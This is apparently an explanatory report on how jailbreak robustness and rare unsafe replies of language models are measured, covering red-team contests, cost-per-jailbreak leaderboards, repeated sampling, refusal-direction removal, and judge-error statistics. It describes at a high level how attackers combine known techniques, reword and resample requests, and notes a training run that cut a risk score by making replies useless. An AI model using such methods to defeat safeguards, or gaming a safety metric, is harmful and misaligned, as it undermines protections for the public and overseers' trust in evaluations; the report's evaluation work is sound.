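Cisco's team designed its own attacks. The AI testing company Gray Swan instead offers prizes to members of the public who can get models to break their rules. Contestants don't know which model they are attacking. Gray Swan also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for an October contest on attacking agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The models in Gray Swan's public contests have their guardrails in place, so they are closer to a real product than the models in Cisco's tests were.

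In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, at 0.3% of attempts, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the easiest, at 11.4%. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the number needed for an even chance of at least one break is

n = log(0.5) / log(1 − p).

If each attempt independently has a 0.3% chance of producing an unsafe response, an attacker needs about 231 attempts for a 50% chance of getting at least one. At 11.4%, the attacker needs six. A person could send 231 messages in a day or two, and a program could do so in minutes.

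However, real attempts, like ordinary queries, are not independent. Attackers reuse what works, and small variations on an attack that doesn't work tend to fail too. Contestants also differ in skill. In Gray Swan's totals for a set of 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. At that rate, 25 independent attempts would have an even chance of producing at least one break, and the average contestant made more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill must also be part of why so few succeeded.

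The figure of 231 is therefore a poor predictor of how many attempts a particular attacker will need. Someone who already has a working method may need only one, while a beginner who keeps trying the same idea may never succeed. A low break rate still makes a model harder to attack, because finding a working method takes more attempts.

Gray Swan also uses attacks from its contests in standing tests of how well models resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. These are the latest results, from November 2026:

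| Model | Chemical misuse, breaks per attempt | Biological misuse, breaks per attempt | Independent attempts for an even chance, biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 11 |

These rates are surprisingly high for the subjects that developers guard most closely. However, the attempts are jailbreaks rather than plain requests, and a single unsafe reply may provide a small part of what a weapon-maker needs. The rates therefore don't mean that one question in 35 yields a weapon, and they don't measure how much harm a successful jailbreak makes possible.

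### Hours of expert work

A project such as making a weapon requires answers to many questions, so a serious attacker wants a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, look for these jailbreaks, often with the developer's cooperation. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they found one in every system they tested.

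Breaking models' safeguards now takes longer. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the Institute's team, compares two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

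That ratio depends partly on whether a known attack worked. The team broke the first model in ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, but had no such quick success with the second, which took seven hours. If somebody published the method used on the second model, the next attacker might break that model in minutes, at least until the developer fixed the flaw. Davies calls time a rough metric and adds that attackers' methods improve along with the defences. The team also breaks models for a living, and a less practised attacker would usually take longer.

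The time needed to break a model varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. One model took about five hours to break on a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Across companies, the times for the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. According to the summary of the talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

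Davies attributes the progress to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to models becoming more capable. In data from a contest the Institute ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. Large and small models also differ little on tests of refusal. Buyers therefore cannot assume that a company's most capable model is also its hardest to break.

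Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, also says that models have become substantially more robust since the company's first contest, in September 2024, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack them. In that contest, Kahn reports, attackers often broke open models from Chinese companies within minutes. They needed many hours to break models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but usually succeeded within about a day.

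### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Expert hours are hard to compare between teams, so FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tries to measure robustness in dollars instead. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that FAR.AI ran on models from four companies in two separate weeks in June and July 2026. The tests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in a domain.

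FAR.AI collected 67 known attack techniques, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. It tried those that worked on at least half of the requests on 24 new ones, then ran the attacks that passed this second stage on the full set.

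| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Expert attacks were much more effective than random ones on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, no attack of either kind was universal in any domain. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for those two models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

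The average cost in the table is what FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to find the first. They imagine someone who tries combinations in random order, tests each on eight requests, drops those that work on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about 100 to confirm that they are reliable. The expected cost is

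price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-copies.

Suppose an attempt costs five cents and 5% of combinations pass the first check. Each combination gets eight attempts, and those that pass get another 95 to reach the 103 that confirmation requires. The attacker therefore makes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per combination on average. If one combination in 50 is universal, the search takes about 638 attempts and costs $32. The correction raises the cost when the successful attacks resemble one another, because ten versions of one trick amount to a single weakness, which is harder to find by chance than one of ten unrelated weaknesses. A correction of 1.5 would bring the cost to $48.

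On this measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where no attack on any of the four models was universal. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the averages to report costs under $300 for both models, and gives a figure of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain.

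For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the announcement puts the cost of a universal jailbreak, if one exists at all, at more than $14,000. When a search finds nothing, the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues substitute the highest success rate consistent with finding nothing, at 95% confidence. The result is $14,200 in every domain where no attack succeeded, including biology for Grok and Gemini. This figure reflects how long FAR.AI searched more than how well a model resists attack, because a longer search without success would have given a higher figure for the same model.

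The search also left out adaptive attacks, which query a model repeatedly and adjust to its answers, because they would have cost too much to run on this scale. Some attacks included follow-up messages, but FAR.AI wrote these in advance and sent them regardless of the model's replies. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The $14,200 is therefore a lower bound for one kind of search, and a skilled attacker who adapts might spend less. The dollar figures also cover only the fees for using the model, not the attacker's time or the work of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's.

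Judge errors weaken the result for biology. When people checked 600 of the replies, the automated judge had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. Some universal jailbreaks in biology may therefore have gone uncounted, because an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold, if the judge missed a third of its successes. The judge did not miss that many for every attack, since ten of the expert's attacks on the older Grok 4.3 passed the threshold in biology. The evidence for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is better, because people also read 100 replies each from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, found no successful jailbreaks.

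Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under it, developers should deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop any known or easily found version of the listed techniques from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The suggested measures include monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering whole conversations instead of single messages, and training the model not to let users override the developer's instructions. FAR.AI considers failing more informative than passing, because a model that fails lacks defences that competitors already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes passing as "a floor, not a clean bill of health", since the model has only resisted common, fixed attacks in a few domains.

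### Can attackers be priced out?

These results could mean that every model can be broken. The UK AI Security Institute's record of breaking every model it tested is the best evidence, because its specialists were free to adapt and kept going until they succeeded. No model in Cisco's study had a multi-turn failure rate below 7.89%, and attackers sometimes broke even the hardest model in Gray Swan's November contest. In a contest to attack agents through instructions hidden in the material they read, 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, "no model came out clean".

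The other reading is that strong safeguards now take more effort to defeat than most attackers will make. FAR.AI's 1,500 failed attacks on each of two models support this, as does the rise in attack time from ten minutes to seven hours. *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, by 0DIN, a security company that promotes its own scanning tool, also supports it. It reports that 130 previously known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model in June 2026, before the testing was complete.

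0DIN's 11 successes against Fable 5 are compatible with FAR.AI finding none a month later. FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on most requests in a dangerous domain, so a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer would not qualify. Anthropic may also have fixed some of the 11 in the meantime. Because of FAR.AI's criterion, its finding in biology is also compatible with Gray Swan's break rates of a few per cent on biological misuse, although the two groups tested different models.

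The two readings are compatible, since one is about whether a successful attack exists and the other is about how hard it is to find. They differ on which attackers remain a concern. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, seems to hold parts of both views. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes him as having been pessimistic about effective defences until recently. Yet days after the leaderboard appeared, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that safeguards are not robust and that researchers consistently get around them.

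Money alone is a weak barrier, since seven hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour would cost $1,400, and a criminal group could afford even $14,200. Skill is harder to obtain, but not out of reach. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and Fredrikson thinks a student without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. An attacker may not need skill at all if somebody publishes a working method. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. An attack can therefore cost almost nothing from the time a method is published until the company fixes the flaw.

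An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon can also choose whichever sufficiently capable model is easiest to break. Making one model hard to break therefore protects the public only if the alternatives are also hard to break or not capable enough to help. Some are currently easy to break. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain they tried, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked without any changes.

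A well-defended model does make attacks harder when the target is the organisation that deploys it. A thief who wants a bank's customer records has to attack the bank's own assistant, because a weaker model elsewhere is no substitute. But the high prices and long hours come from tests on weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have concentrated their efforts. The same model that took five hours to break on biology took ten minutes on other subjects. The bank would need to test how well its assistant protects customer records, because resistance to requests about weapons is little evidence of that.

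## Rare failures that appear only with repeated sampling

The attackers in those tests kept changing their prompts until one worked. An unsafe reply can also appear when someone sends the same prompt again, because the model draws each reply at random. Suppose a model's query risk (the probability of an unsafe reply to one prompt, sampled once) is one in a thousand on each of 313 harmful prompts. A test with one reply per prompt would have a 73% chance of finding no failures. With 10,000 replies per prompt, each prompt would produce ten failures on average.

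Testers who use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, can miss even common failures. If a model would open with a refusal 60% of the time and with an answer 40% of the time, greedy decoding picks the refusal every time.

### Ten thousand replies per prompt

Angell and colleagues measured how much unsafe behavior a test misses when it samples only one reply per request. They used the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, which ask for harmful help directly, without a jailbreak, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They had five small open-weight models answer each request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0.

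| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request if at least one of its 10,000 replies was harmful, so it isn't an unsafe response rate. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B shows only that at least 0.0074% of the model's replies were harmful. The two columns also differ in temperature, so some of the gap between them might have appeared with a single reply per request at temperature 1.0.

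On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply within 100 attempts to 11% of them, and Qwen2.5-7B to 17%. After about 1,000 attempts per request, Llama's percentage was higher than Qwen's. This would happen if Qwen's risk were concentrated in fewer requests than Llama's. A buyer who expects one-off requests could reasonably prefer Llama, while one who expects users to retry the same request many times could prefer Qwen.

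### Could judge errors explain the result?

Taking many replies per request gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000, a request with 10,000 safe replies has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A false-alarm rate of one in 7,400 would alone produce the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and one in 51,000 would produce the 17.9% for Olmo.

The judge is a small model that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, trained to score from 0 to 1 how useful a reply would be to someone with the harmful goal. Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. Souly and colleagues had compared the judge's scores with the median rating from five people on 1,361 replies. The judge scored replies 0.023 too low on average, with a typical error of 0.084. This is accurate enough for comparing jailbreaks, but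 the sample is far too small to establish a false-alarm rate near one in 10,000. Even if the judge made no false alarms on 1,361 safe replies, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 450, at 95% confidence. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but they report no human check of the replies this one flagged.

The results offer some reassurance about the judge's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe replies on every request, about 63% of Olmo's requests should have produced a flag, but only 17.9% did. The judge must therefore be more accurate than that on most of Olmo's refusals, though it could do worse on Llama's if Llama words its refusals differently. False alarms are also less of a problem with 100 replies per request, where the same error rate would affect only about 1% of requests, compared with the 11% and 17% observed.

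Two other papers corrected repeated-sampling results for false alarms by the judge. Best-of-N sampling succeeds if the judge flags any one of N replies. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), it went from the most successful attack to the least successful after the correction. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports large drops in success rate in some settings, but sampling remained highly effective because most successful runs contained several harmful replies.

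A tester can reduce the problem by requiring several flagged replies before counting a request as a failure, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends. If a judge wrongly flags an average of one in 10,000 safe replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of five or more false alarms in 10,000 safe replies is about 0.4%. However, a judge that misreads a certain kind of refusal will probably misread it every time, so a person should still read some of the flagged replies.

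Many requests therefore do seem to have a small, non-zero query risk in these models, but the exact percentages are uncertain and can't be applied to the leading commercial products. Angell and colleagues tested small models that do not reason before replying, in single exchanges and without filters. The failures they found were direct answers to direct requests, which a filter should catch more easily than disguised ones, so the risk for a filtered frontier model could be much lower without being zero.

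### Estimating a rare risk from a few hundred replies

Drawing 10,000 replies per request takes a lot of compute, and it usually finds no failures if only one reply in a million is unsafe. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed with importance sampling. They sample from a version of the model that misbehaves often, then correct for how much more often it misbehaves than the original.

Researchers can make an unsafe version of the model without retraining it. They run the original model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then subtract the average internal activations for one set from those for the other to find candidate directions associated with refusing. They choose the direction that works best on further prompts and partly remove it while the model runs, which makes refusals less likely. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they can also blend the two models'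 token probabilities or let the unsafe version write only the opening of a reply. They test different settings on a tenth of the requests and choose those that should give the least noisy estimates.

They then draw k replies from the unsafe version and have the judge mark each one. A harmful reply counts for more or less depending on how likely the original model was to write it. For a prompt c and replies x_1 to x_k, the estimated query risk is

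(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c).

Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, p is the reply's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe version. The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every reply the original can.

Suppose the original model can give only one harmful reply to a prompt, with probability 0.0001, and the unsafe version gives that reply with probability 0.2. About 100 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful. Each harmful sample has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, with a typical error of about 9%. 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time, and reaching the same precision would take about 1.25 million samples.

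The method does worse if the unsafe version rarely gives some of the harmful replies. For example, a second harmful reply might also have probability 0.0001 under the original model but only 0.0002 under the unsafe version, which would bring the true risk to 0.0002. About 90% of the time, the second reply won't appear in 500 samples, and the estimate will be near 0.0001. If it appears once, it has a weight of 0.5 and raises the estimate to about 0.0011, more than five times too high.

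Real models can give a huge number of different harmful replies, so the reduction in samples is smaller than in the first example. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling, and could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Most of their estimates from 1,000 replies agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. They found similar reductions for sycophancy and invented facts, using harmless questions such as one about the mating habits of the nonexistent "Pacific Tree Octopus".

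The comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no unsafe responses, so it does not test the method on much smaller risks. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated risk was 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Direct sampling could not check such figures, so they are best read as "very small".

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied a related problem with known answers. They estimated how often random inputs would make very small models choose a particular token, at rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Methods that searched for such inputs often found none and estimated the rate as zero, while a method that recombined internal activations tended to overestimate it. Their own method was less biased, but the activation method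 did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, so a safety team might reasonably prefer it for catastrophic failures.

Importance sampling as Angell and colleagues use it requires the model's weights, so the developer of a closed model can run it but a customer can't. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only prompts and replies. It keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme replies, generates variations on them and repeats. The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares that pass each stage. For example, if two stages each keep the top tenth and half of the final set crosses the failure threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5%.

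In tests on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method worked with as few as 200 evaluations, but it measured excessively long output rather than harm. Measuring harm this way would require a graded score, because the early stages can't rank results using only a yes-or-no verdict. The prompts also come from a mathematical construction instead of real users, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

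### The effect of harmless rewording

A query risk applies to one exact wording. For a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 replies to the original and 100 to whichever of its 25 plain rewordings had the highest estimated risk:

| Model | Original wording produced a harmful reply | Riskiest rewording did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

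For Llama-3.1-8B, the risk on a single request, the question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

Choosing the worst of 25 versions exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. Some versions were also milder than the originals, so the model may sometimes have been right to treat them differently. For example, a request to "spy on people" with a drone became a request to "monitor individuals", and a request to "trick" a shop into a refund became a question about how to proceed legally. But most of the rewordings kept the harmful purpose, so a low risk on one phrasing is weak evidence that the risk will be low on the next user's phrasing.

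Rewording and resampling work well together for an attacker. Trying 25 versions of a request 100 times each takes 2,500 attempts, a quarter of the number used for each request in the main experiment. One user could send that many to a small deployed model in an afternoon unless the operator limits repeated requests.

### Forecasting the worst query in a larger deployment

A test set of 1,000 prompts probably doesn't contain the riskiest of the 100,000 that users will send later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from those later prompts by extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with a chosen behaviour. A prompt that has never produced the behaviour can still have a measurable probability of doing so.

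They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, then convert that score back to a probability.

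On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Continuing the pattern gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
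|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000.

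The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 on average. Larger test sets reduced the error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

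Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence about the substance, which is easy to compute but misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In cases where no test prompt produced the keyword more than half the time but at least one later prompt did, the forecast correctly put the highest rate above 50% in 75% of cases. The keyword can also appear in a harmless warning, so this was an imperfect measure of harm.

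The same forecasts can estimate the chance of at least one harmful reply across a whole deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the estimate during deployment to give warning before failures become common.

### When future queries differ from the tested ones

The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test it under a different distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. Even when the distribution is unchanged, a small test set can miss a rare kind of prompt, in which case the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts. If 0.32% of prompts use an unusually effective attack, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

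Those percentages match an experiment in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) designed to make the forecast fail. They also tested the forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true maximum probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

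This test was harsher than the original one because each forecast used only 44 prompts and the factors come from the least favourable deployment size. Whether the forecasts were too high or too low also depended on the size of the test set. On a closely related measure for the smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer could check for this by holding out part of a large prompt set and using the rest to forecast the worst case in the held-out part.

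Angell and colleagues ran a check of this kind with their query-risk estimates. They put 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests in a test set and used it to predict the risks in the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a query risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. For example, if 1% of test prompts exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 63%. The predictions were accurate, but the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both sets, which makes the task easier than predicting risks on new subjects. This version also can't predict a risk higher than any in the test set, because it does not extrapolate beyond the observed risks.

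Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, then train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a milder version of the training reduced the squared error about threefold, and the models still answered ordinary questions normally.

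An earlier attempt on those prompts had seemed to work even better, but the researchers found that the replies were mostly asterisks. The training had lowered the risk score by making the model useless. A model could also learn to delay its failures until after the first token, where this score would miss them, so Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking trained models with measurements that were not used in the training.

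## What a test result proves about the true rate

If a model gives 1,000 replies in a safety test and none is unsafe, its true unsafe response rate over all the prompts the test represents could still be above zero. How high it could be depends first on the number of independent trials, then on the judge's accuracy and whether the model behaves the same way outside the test.

### Clean results and the rule of three

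If each reply is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n safe replies in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any model with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The solution is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit of 3% after 100 clean trials and 0.3% after 1,000. To support a claim of one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean trials.

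If a model has no failures in 100 trials, its true failure rate may be far below the 3% upper limit, but the test is too small to tell. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 10.5 for five. For example, a system that only just earns AILuminate's top grade, with 11 violations on 12,000 prompts, could have a true rate as high as 0.15%, even if every prompt is an independent trial and the judge makes no errors. The upper limit would be below the grade's 0.1% threshold only if the system had six violations or fewer.

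### When prompts stop counting as separate trials

Test prompts made from one template are less independent the more the result for one predicts the results for the others. For example, a tester can make 1,000 prompts by asking the model to explain a different crime each time, always for a novel. If the model refuses them all because it detects that the novel is a pretext, the 1,000 refusals are little better than a single trial for predicting how it handles other tricks. The prompts provide more separate information if the response depends on the crime.

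The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical results within each group). If n prompts come in groups of m, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, describe C-SafeQA, a Chinese-language safety test with 9,415 prompts. They wrote two prompts for each of 269 points in a safety policy, then altered them in various ways, which gives 35 prompts per point. The 9,415 prompts are worth about 2,140 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, 523 if it is 0.5 and only 269 if it is 1. On two popular benchmarks, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for such groups could more than triple the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. That is equivalent to losing about eight ninths of the questions.

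Repeated replies to the same prompt may not be independent, so counting each as a separate test can understate the uncertainty. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, tested whether models controlling a robot would carry out normally harmless instructions that the situation had made dangerous, such as putting a knife down when the only free space is a child's toy box. Each model did eleven tasks ten times each. If a model completed all 110 runs safely, the 95% upper confidence limit on its unsafe rate would be 2.7% if the runs were independent, but 24% if all ten runs of a task always ended the same way. Alt therefore treats the task as the unit when calculating uncertainty. More runs would improve the estimate for those eleven tasks but provide little information about other tasks.

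### Is one model safer than another?

In Cisco's single-prompt test, 2.19% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. Each model received 2,006 prompts, so these rates represent 44 and 55 failures. The standard error of a rate p measured on n independent prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two separate tests is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 0.49 percentage points here. The observed difference is 0.55 points, and the measured rates of two equally safe models would differ by at least that much in about one comparison in four. A tester would need about 12,500 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. Conley and Chang publish a margin of error for each model to discourage readers from ranking models on small differences.

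Ranking more models produces more false differences. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so if all fifteen were equally safe, about five pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

A paired comparison can detect smaller differences. If both models answer the same prompts, the tester can ignore the prompts that both fail or both pass, since these don't favour either model. When the models are equally safe, each remaining prompt is like a coin toss between them. The same totals of 44 and 55 can then be weak or fairly strong evidence:

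| Prompts both models fail | Only Claude Opus 4.5 fails | Only GPT-5.4 fails | Chance of so large a difference if equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 55 | 31% |
| 30 | 14 | 25 | 11% |
| 40 | 4 | 15 | 2% |

The overlaps in the table are invented, because they can't be calculated from totals alone. A buyer needs the results for each prompt to find the real ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula for the paired standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences on individual prompts divided by √n. In the last row, the paired standard error is 0.22 points, less than half the unpaired figure. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing as a general practice because it makes a test more powerful without requiring more data.

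### Correcting for the judge's errors

These calculations assume that the judge is always right. In practice, as in the tests of filters, missed failures lower the reported rate and false alarms raise it. If the true rate is 0.5%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe replies will report 0.45% + 1.99%, or about 2.4%. That is nearly five times the true rate, and only 18% of the flagged replies are unsafe.

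Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. For unsafe rates, it is

t = (reported rate − w) / (c − w),

where t is the true rate, c the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, and w the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. In the example, (2.44% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) gives back 0.5%. The tester has to estimate c and w from replies that people have also labelled, and small errors in w matter greatly when failures are rare. If the judge really flags 1.5% of safe replies instead of 2%, the same reported rate implies a true rate of 1.1%. If it flags 2.5%, the corrected rate is below zero.

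Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose the test has 10,000 replies, and people have labelled 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe replies to measure the judge's errors. Without small-sample adjustments, an estimate of 0.5% means the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1.5%. Collecting ten times as many test replies would barely narrow this interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from w. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become much worse when the judge is weak or the labelled replies don't resemble the test.

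When failures are rare, people can instead read everything the judge flags. In the example they would read about 244 replies and find about 45 unsafe ones. This removes the false alarms but not the misses. Misses are a particular problem when a test finds nothing. If the judge catches only a share c of failures, the upper limit after n clean verdicts rises from 3/n to 3/(c × n).

### How accurate are model judges?

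Yang and colleagues compared seven judge models with reference labels on about 35,000 replies to altered prompts. The last two columns use each judge's measured errors to calculate the rate it would report:

| Judge | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged | Reported if the true rate is 0.5% | Reported if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
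| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 8.3% | 15.1% |
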